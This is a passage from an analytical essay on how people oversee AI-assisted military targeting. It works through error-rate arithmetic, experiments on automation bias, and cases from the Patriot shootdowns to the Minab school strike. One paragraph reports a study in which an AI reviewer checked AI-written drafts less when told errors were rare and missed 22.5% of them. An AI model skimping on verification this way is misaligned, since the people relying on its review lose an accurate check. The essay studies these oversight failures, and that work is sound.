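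Critics object that combat is too varied for rules written in advance. Santoro answers that a stressed human will probably also fail in a situation too novel for a well-trained model. That is fair if both must decide immediately, but an officer who is unsure can hold fire and ask for help, while software does so only if its designers built in that option.

The ICRC's position paper contains the most serious objection. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The user must therefore judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and period of use, allowing for foreseeable changes. A commander can do this for a weapon that attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea, but one who uses a weapon over farmland for two hours would have to consider drilling rigs, combine harvesters and an ambulance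 that stops beside a real launcher.

Wood accepts that such a weapon may hit a bulldozer, and compares this with throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The thrower controls the grenade but not everything that follows. This is a good answer to the charge that nobody was in control, but a commander cannot use it to decide how much risk to accept. In practice, Wood and the ICRC agree on tight limits of place, time and target. They differ over unforeseen changes after launch, which only a supervisor could respond to.

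### Counting the errors that get through

Part of the dispute is about quantities, and a hypothetical calculation makes them easier to see. Suppose that software produces *N* = 1,000 outputs, each naming a vehicle as a missile launcher, and that its error rate *e* is 10%, so 100 are wrong. An approver has a catch rate *c* of 0.6. The number of errors that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) = 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 40.

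To stop an error, a supervisor must notice it and act in time. If the chance of noticing is again 0.6 and the chance of acting in time is 0.5, the supervisor stops 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of errors, and the other 70% get through.

Control set in advance aims to reduce the error rate, *e*, instead. Suppose tighter limits and better testing cut it to 4%, and the number of outputs stays at 1,000 to keep the comparison simple.

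| Arrangement | Error rate | Share of errors stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody watching | 10% | 0% | 100 |
| Supervision | 10% | 30% | 70 |
| Approval | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| Tighter limits, nobody watching | 4% | 0% | 40 |
| Tighter limits and supervision | 4% | 30% | 28 |
| Tighter limits and approval | 4% | 60% | 16 |

With these numbers, good limits do as much as an approver, and using both does better than either alone. Santoro's claim that a last-second check adds little would hold if *c* were close to zero. When *c* is 0.6, the check removes most of the errors the designers left behind.

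### Reviewing time

Reviewing 1,000 outputs at 20 seconds each takes 5.6 hours, which one officer can manage in a shift. At ten minutes each, it takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical study of civilian institutions, uses the same error formula and adds the condition that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Beyond that point, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get less attention, and the catch rate falls. The paper cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less often valid.

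An officer who insists on ten minutes per output but has only 5.6 hours will review 33 of the 1,000. If outputs need approval, the other 967 have no effect, and the unit loses about 870 correct ones. If the officer only supervises, all 967 take effect, including about 97 errors.

Extra review time also brings diminishing returns. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers catch the easiest errors first, and each further minute catches fewer. If every minute removed half of the remaining errors, 100 errors would fall to 50, then 25, then about 12. Each minute also delays everything waiting in the queue, so when reviewers in the model are busy, they pass whatever looks low-risk without checking it. A drilling rig that the software has labelled a launcher with 98% confidence might well get through unchecked.

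More accurate software does not necessarily solve the problem, because reviewers may check it less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI model that checked AI-written drafts against company accounts. When the reviewer was told that errors were rarer, it checked less and missed 22.5% of them, compared with none otherwise. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up the relevant line, so it missed errors only when it didn't look. People may behave differently, and only experiments on human reviewers can settle that. If people do check less, the gain from better software can disappear. For example, if the error rate falls from 10% to 5% but the share of errors caught falls from 60% to 20%, 40 errors per 1,000 outputs still get through, the same number as before.

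### The cost of rejecting good outputs

Reviewers also refuse outputs that were right. In the example 900 of the 1,000 are correct, and an approver who refuses 10% of them discards 90. The catch rate conceals this loss, since an officer who refuses everything has a perfect one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people use AI, therefore scores the hit rate *H* (here the catch rate) together with the false-alarm rate *FA* (the share of good outputs rejected). Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, combines the two into a measure of how well a reviewer tells good from bad:

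*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*FA*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For *H* = 0.6 and *FA* = 0.1, *d′* is about 1.53.

Suppose a unit has just hit a farmer's truck, and its approving officer becomes more suspicious but no better at reading images. The catch rate rises to 80%. Because *d′* has not changed, the false-alarm rate must also rise, to about 24%. Now 20 errors get through instead of 40, but the officer rejects about 220 good outputs instead of 90. The change is worthwhile only if letting an error through does more than about six and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good output.

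For a truck beside a barn, many commanders would accept refusing more good outputs to catch more errors. On a ship under missile attack, each wrongly refused engagement could kill the crew, so supervision is easier to defend there. Better photographs or training would raise *d′*, letting the officer catch more errors without refusing more good outputs.

### When the reviewer and the machine share their inputs

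The formula treats every wrong output as equally easy to catch. But an approver who sees the same blurred photograph as the software may be misled in the same way. According to an essay from the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?*, meaningful oversight is plausible when people keep independent sources of information, but may be illusory when they rely on the machine's. Santoro's case against last-second overrides likewise concerns an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". An officer who can telephone the village and ask about drilling work is much better placed to catch a mistake.

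Adding a second approver, a common remedy, also helps less when both approvers rely on the same inputs. If two approvers independently catch 60% of 100 errors each, 16 errors get past both, compared with 40 for a single approver. Suppose instead that 50 of the errors are obvious and each approver catches 90% of them, while the other 50 come from misleading photographs and each approver catches only 30%. Each approver still catches 60% overall, but about 25 errors get past both, nearly all of them from the misleading photographs.

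*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) works through a similar hypothetical case in medicine. Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and a language model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%. The clinicians are therefore wrong in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, about twice their overall error rate. The paper also cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict, and explains that some inputs are harder for everyone.

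One recommendation is that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the machine's. A targeting officer could likewise record a judgment of the original photograph before seeing the machine's label. This takes longer than approving a label, and it does not help if the photograph itself is misleading. In that case, a radio intercept or a report from someone on the ground would help more.

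### The figures that evidence must supply

To compare the arrangements for a real system, a commander would need the system's error rate where the unit will use it and an estimate of how much limits and testing reduce that rate. The commander would also need the catch rate and false-alarm rate of the people overseeing it at the speed they actually work, the share of noticed errors they can stop in time, and how often they fail on the same cases as the machine. Figures from a quiet week may not apply in a busy one. If volume triples and the error rate halves, the number of errors that get through rises from 40 to 60 even if the catch rate stays the same, and the extra work will probably lower the catch rate.

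Averages also don't show how serious the errors are. Forty wrong strikes might destroy forty abandoned trucks, or thirty-nine trucks and a full bus, and a reviewer with a high catch rate may be stopping mostly the harmless mistakes. Evaluators can record these outcomes separately, but measurement can't determine how many missed launchers are acceptable to spare one drilling crew. Someone has to decide that before an officer sees the first output.

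## Experiments on people who review machine advice

Experiments can supply some of these figures because the researcher knows which advice was wrong. Most test for automation bias, which takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, like an officer who approves a strike on the drilling rig because the software labeled it a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, the software misses a real launcher in the next valley, and nobody searches there. Researchers also look for the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects advice worth following.

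A single mistake does not prove that a person relies on a machine too much or too little. If the machine is right 99 times in 100, an officer who accepts its one wrong answer may have been unlucky. To call someone's reliance excessive, a researcher has to compare it with the machine's accuracy.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults to decide from a few features whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The sample had 1,000 people each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants first completed five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. On average, they got just over half of these right, barely better than guessing.

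Participants then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden. In some rounds they received no advice and their first answer stood. In the others, a "team member" offered an identification after the participant answered, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing".

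Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right only about half the time, so it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of those rounds, regardless of the participant's skill. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer the adviser had confirmed, participants switched in roughly 46% of disagreements.

The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot. The rates can't establish that, because they include both changes that corrected an answer and changes that made it wrong. Accuracy results give the interpretation some support. Among people who had done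 badly during practice, accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

Participants also deferred to the AI less often when they had reason to trust their own judgment. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of those who got every round right. Hearing that the AI had been extensively tested made participants switch more often, by 1.7 percentage points.

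But the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. The advice was right half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Participants would have done best to ignore it, but they had no way of knowing that. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people defer to advice than of whether they defer too often.

### The West Point comparison

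In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
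|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where correct advice could not mislead anyone. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The plausible range is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

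The 229 "rejections" of correct advice must include many rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and the cadet kept it. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they received correct advice about 258 times. If all 229 rejections had been real disagreements, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of those 258 rounds. They were wrong only 23% of the time in practice, and even someone guessing would be wrong only half the time.

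If the cadets did as well as they had in practice, correct advice contradicted only about 59 of their first answers. Real rejections then made up at most 11% of their rounds and, by the same reasoning, at most 24% of the civilians' rounds. The two published figures are nearly equal mainly because the advice was right half the time for everyone and people seldom changed an answer that it confirmed.

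These counts do not support either of Kahn and colleagues' conclusions, that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups and that whatever protected cadets from bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The researchers do acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

The share of wrong advice that gets past a reviewer is also larger than the last row suggests, because some reviewers make the same mistake on their own. Out of 100 wrong identifications, about 23 would match a cadet's own wrong first answer, and about eight more would lead a cadet to abandon a right one. Cadets would therefore catch roughly 69%, and civilians about 34%. These rough estimates assume that reviewers' own answers were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, but time pressure probably made them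 less accurate.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, which may explain much of their resistance to wrong advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools spread widely in between. Kahn and colleagues rightly reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but such knowledge may still affect whether someone believes an algorithm.

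Cadets were also more sceptical of AI. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7. Cadets deferred nearly twice as often to an adviser described as extensively tested as to one described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. That is reasonable if the description is accurate, but cadets who believe test reports are also more easily misled by an inaccurate one.

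The setting also limits the findings. The 236 cadets volunteered from a class of 529 and earned a small amount of course credit. They were students, not serving operators, and misjudging a wing put no lives at risk. The task could not produce errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Israeli personnel and Australian trainees

Two recent studies used tasks closer to real decisions about force, and neither found people deferring to the machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that tested a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, a University of Haifa law lecturer who ran the study with two colleagues, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI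 on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap.

Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. A gap in approvals between the software and an intelligence officer shows which source people prefer, but not how many wrong recommendations they would stop, which a commander needs to know. Closing the gap wouldn't necessarily improve decisions, since people who trust the software as much as the officer may also accept more of its mistakes.

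In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) put 81 Australian trainee officers in the role of a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 short clips in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers and took out a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainee either clicked to shoot or held fire. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and these labels could be right or wrong. The other clips had no labels.

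The labels made no significant difference. In clear footage, trainees decided correctly 78.6% of the time with right labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was too easy, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group. That group did best with wrong labels (72.2%), followed by right labels (69.4%) and no labels (66.7%). This order suggests that the differences were due to chance. The second group had only 27 people, and each of its percentages comes from about 108 decisions, so a real difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

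The object the stranger carried mattered far more. For a stranger in military clothing in the clear footage, the researchers' model predicts a correct decision 94% of the time if the object was a rifle but only 32% if it was an oddly shaped camera, which means about two in three trainees would shoot the person with the camera. The researchers' graph sorts answers by what trainees did. It shows that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct but only 68.9% of decisions to shoot, so almost a third of the shots were at someone without a weapon. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret these figures as a tendency to hesitate, but they look more like a sign of haste.

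The unusual camera, like the drilling rig, was a harmless object that resembled a weapon. A correct label could have helped, but trainees seem to have trusted their own eyes instead, and most remained confident even when they were wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest that the briefing may have contributed to this, because it warned everyone that labels could be wrong. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the size of the warning's effect is unknown.

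### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) measured how much officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many with decades of service, trusted different kinds of military AI. In October 2023, each officer rated a series of hypothetical systems that varied at random in nine respects, including precision, autonomy, purpose and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with average trust falling to 0.47 at the highest death toll.

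Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. It shows that they don't endorse machines uncritically, but the officers were rating descriptions that stated the precision and the death toll. An officer who has twenty seconds to decide about a flagged truck on a screen has neither figure, and may accept a recommendation from a kind of system that he or she would have rated poorly.

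### Rare errors and long watches

The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, and no unit would knowingly field software that unreliable. Rarer errors are probably harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because occasional failures keep users checking. Similarly, the AI reviewer looked up fewer figures when it expected fewer errors. The 69% catch rate with half the advice wrong could therefore be much higher than the rate for software that errs once in a hundred cases.

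The experiments were also short. Participants took a median of 12 minutes to complete the West Point survey, and they had to respond to every picture. Someone who supervises a drone may watch for hours while nothing goes wrong, and then has to notice when something does. The most likely failure in that job is an error of omission, which none of these experiments measured. The Australian clips without labels don't measure it either, because the trainees had no software to rely on in those clips.

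Research on sustained monitoring suggests that supervisors become less effective over long watches. Mitchell and colleagues cite an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system does more by itself, its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, and so is least prepared when help is most needed. Their recent evidence comes largely from programmers who supervise AI agents that write code. Some describe "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying attention to what they are approving, and others lose touch with the code and struggle to fix even simple faults. Unlike these programmers, a supervisor facing a thirty-second countdown has no time to stop and reread.

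Supervision can work when the watch is brief and the task is narrow. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer holds the correct angle better than they can. The flight manual's instructions are to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. A launch lasts only seconds, and the pilot knows exactly when to pay attention. The earlier calculation assumed that a supervisor has a 0.6 chance of noticing an error, which may be too high for the fourth hour of a quiet patrol.

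None of the military experiments asked anyone to check a written summary, but Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers also treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An officer who reads a smooth paragraph about the farming district, with thirty report numbers at the end, might similarly assume that it leaves nothing out.

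### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The largest measured effect may be due to education. After adjustment, cadets were about ten percentage points less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and making decisions with it, but nobody was randomly assigned to that teaching. The academy also selects its students, and these cadets were better at the task from the start. A randomized trial would train a randomly chosen half of a group of officers and compare their catch rates and false-alarm rates with those of the other half.

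More detailed explanations made the Israeli participants more willing to accept the software's recommendations, and the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* also reports more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. According to that review, the most effective designs get people to question an output and verify it independently. In the launcher case, a button that opens the original photograph would probably help more than a sentence about why the software chose the truck.

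Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important steps, displays that help a returning supervisor catch up, rotation between tasks, training in recognising fatigue, and regular practice without the machine. These are sensible inferences from older research on automation, but a unit that adopts them will have to measure for itself whether its reviewers catch more errors, for example by planting known errors among the real outputs.

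Every participant in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before seeing any advice, a safeguard that Amoei and colleagues recommend for clinicians. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with a machine when they see its decision before forming their own. Targeting software that displays "launcher, 98%" over the photograph gives the officer no chance to judge first, so the West Point results may understate automation bias in a real headquarters. The experiments cannot show how much the safeguard helped, because no participants saw the advice first. An army could easily test this by hiding the label from half of its reviewers until they had answered.

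## The record of air defence and AI-assisted targeting in war

Wartime records cover people who believed a missile was about to hit them, a belief that experiments cannot create. However, investigators have to work out afterwards what those people saw and knew. The fullest records come from air defence, where crews supervised weapons that could fire by themselves decades before anyone used a language model to rank targets.

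### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them by features such as speed, height and course, and a small crew watches the results on screens in a van. The crew is on the loop in automatic mode and in the loop in semi-automatic mode.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base. Both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's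 transponder should answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

A person therefore made the decision, but with very little information apart from the computer's label. The board found that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, because it covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. Trainers had taught the crew to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and nobody had loaded the codes for a second type of check into the battery's equipment. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if the crew had waited. But if the missile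 had been real, it could have killed the crew while they waited.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, reconstructs how this happened. The battery was in automatic mode, but its crew kept the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing immediately. When a false missile track appeared, an officer at the battalion's headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare them, but the computer already had a target and permission to attack it, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people who took the launchers off standby did not realise that this was the last human action needed before firing.

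The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It found that crews had operated the system largely automatically and that the army had trained them to trust the software. That approach suited defence against a heavy missile attack, which Iraq never launched. The board recommended that operators be more involved and have more control, with new displays, software and training. It also wanted better identification of friendly aircraft and a shared picture of the airspace. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, later argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews who supervise automation need more training than crews who work by hand, because they have to know when the machine is likely to be wrong.

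The error rate depends heavily on what is counted. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of these engagements were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was about one shootdown per 20,500 flights. The board noted that with some 60 Patriot batteries in the field, friendly aircraft may have crossed a battery's view millions of times, in which case even a very rare fault would kill someone. A pilot would care most about the rate per flight, but a crew deciding whether to believe a threat label should consider the 18%, because it is much closer to the chance that the labelled object is friendly.

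### USS Vincennes and the Aegis comparison

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, the navy's system for tracking and engaging aircraft and missiles. Sailors wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although Aegis had correctly recorded it climbing. They also linked it to a military transponder code, which probably came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's inquiry, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

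Fogarty found that Aegis had the correct altitude and a transponder code consistent with an airliner, but people still had to put these together and decide what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Fogarty's findings support a narrower claim, because no one seems to have considered an identification of "airliner" from Aegis and overruled it. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. The large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive readings on a smaller display to tell whether the plane was climbing. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

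The inquiry led to recommendations for better displays, and the navy later funded a long research programme on decisions under stress. These remedies addressed people's misreading of correct data, which had led to the deaths of the airliner's passengers. The remedies for Patriot were different because the Tornado's crew died when people accepted a wrong label.

Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared Patriot and Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The two systems do similar work and both can fire automatically. The researchers found that the army had leaned towards operating Patriot automatically and trained its crews to trust it, while the navy had treated Aegis more as a tool for a commander who chooses how much to automate in each situation. They attribute much of the difference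 to doctrine, training and organisation.

That is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of those choices. An Aegis captain usually has about two decades of service and a room full of specialists, while a Patriot van holds two or three people, often under a lieutenant. Aegis ships also operate in different airspace and face different threats. In December 2024, a month after the paper appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The navy's practice may still be better, but it does not rule out this kind of error.

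### Lavender and the 20-second review

Officers who approve a list of targets usually have more time to decide than air-defence crews, who are reacting to something that may be about to hit them. Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The dispute over it centres on how much of the available time officers use before approving targets.

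In *'Lavender'*, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, Yuval Abraham described the Israeli army's AI targeting system of that name, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war in Gaza the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army had adopted the system's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time.

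If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so this figure is not a death toll. It also has a margin of error. With a sample of 400, for example, a measured error rate of 10% would be consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 13%. The reported check would have removed very few of these errors, because it could catch only women whom the system had marked as men. A man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone would have passed.

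The Israeli army denied the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, judge that the description of officers with only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

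This changes who would be responsible for the errors more than how many there were. A commander who lowers the score needed to make the list gets more names, and probably a larger share of wrong ones, before any officer starts a review. The accounts could also be true of different units, since some may have checked names in 20 seconds while others followed the official procedure, and six officers cannot represent every unit. Kahn and colleagues deal with the matter in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside. The army has not published records of how long each review took or how often officers refused, which would settle the question.

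### Maven in the Iran war

The United States used the Maven Smart System on a much larger scale in 2026. Palantir builds the system, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports. In a Palantir video from March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed it turning detections into a queue of possible targets for military leaders. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Stanley said staff had previously moved these detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

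Before the war, the best-known evidence for Maven was an army unit that used about 20 people to do work that had taken more than 2,000 in 2003. Kahn and colleagues describe the two groups' performance as comparable, but the comparison is usually about speed and staffing and gives little information about how many targets each group got wrong. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old by the standards of AI and measure object recognition in images. They don't show how Maven performed in 2026 or how often a person corrected it.

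By then Maven also contained Claude, Anthropic's language model. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the combination to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). By the White House's count, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that these included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence sites. Maven supported almost all of the strikes, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026).

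The pace alone does not establish critics' claim that nobody could have checked the targets properly. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which is too fast for one officer. But if each target needs ten minutes, seven people on duty at all times could review them all, and a large headquarters has far more staff than that. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the region until 2025, has said that his command built its system to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours and that the growing volume of data also required more people to review targets. The Pentagon has not published how many people did the reviews, how long the reviews took or how many targets were refused, all of which an outsider would need to know to judge them.

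The word "generate" may also mislead. Armed forces prepare files on an enemy's fixed bases for years, and many of the first day's targets presumably came from such files. If so, the software gathered and ranked existing entries, and an old mistake in a file could pass through it unchanged.

In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the US military introduced AI there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI makes strikes safer by default. It does not show that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and the number of strikes rose.

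### What investigators know about the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

The evidence of American responsibility is strong. The missile was a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to have. Reuters first reported on 5 March that an initial US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, a finding Stewart and Ali (2026) repeat in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

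The school building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. The New York Times (2026) found that watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances had been opened, the walls had been painted blue and pink, and a sports field had been marked out in paint on the asphalt.

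The reason US forces nevertheless attacked it is less certain, because that part of the account comes mostly from unnamed officials. They told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, had passed the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as military. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people who planned the strike because their systems were not connected. Sources also told CNN that the databases had warned that information about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

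These accounts are consistent, and a US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. But the Pentagon has not confirmed the claim about expediency, which is the most serious because it suggests that people had a warning and chose not to act on it.

In September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard than a criminal court would need to convict someone. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises the finding as intentional targeting of the school, which is easy to misread as meaning that US forces knew it was full of children. The mission concluded only that they had aimed at that building and had been reckless about what it was. It cited civil society groups that considered outdated intelligence the most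 likely cause, so its report supports the officials' account but adds little independent evidence about what happened inside the headquarters.

### Whether AI played a part at Minab

No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school, and no published investigation rules out a smaller role for AI. The New York Times reported in March that the military was examining whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. According to Futurism, officials told the paper that it was "human error" in any case. The claim that AI was to blame could mean several things, and the evidence differs for each.

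| Possible role | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Software mistook the school for a military building | The military considered it worth investigating | The Defense Intelligence Agency's code already marked the building as military, according to The New York Times |
| Software passed on the old label or moved the site up the list | Maven supported almost all strikes, according to Hudson | No published record traces this target through Maven |
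| Faster targeting left people less time to check | Commanders were in a rush for targets, according to Cohen's sources | Commanders have rushed at the start of wars without AI |

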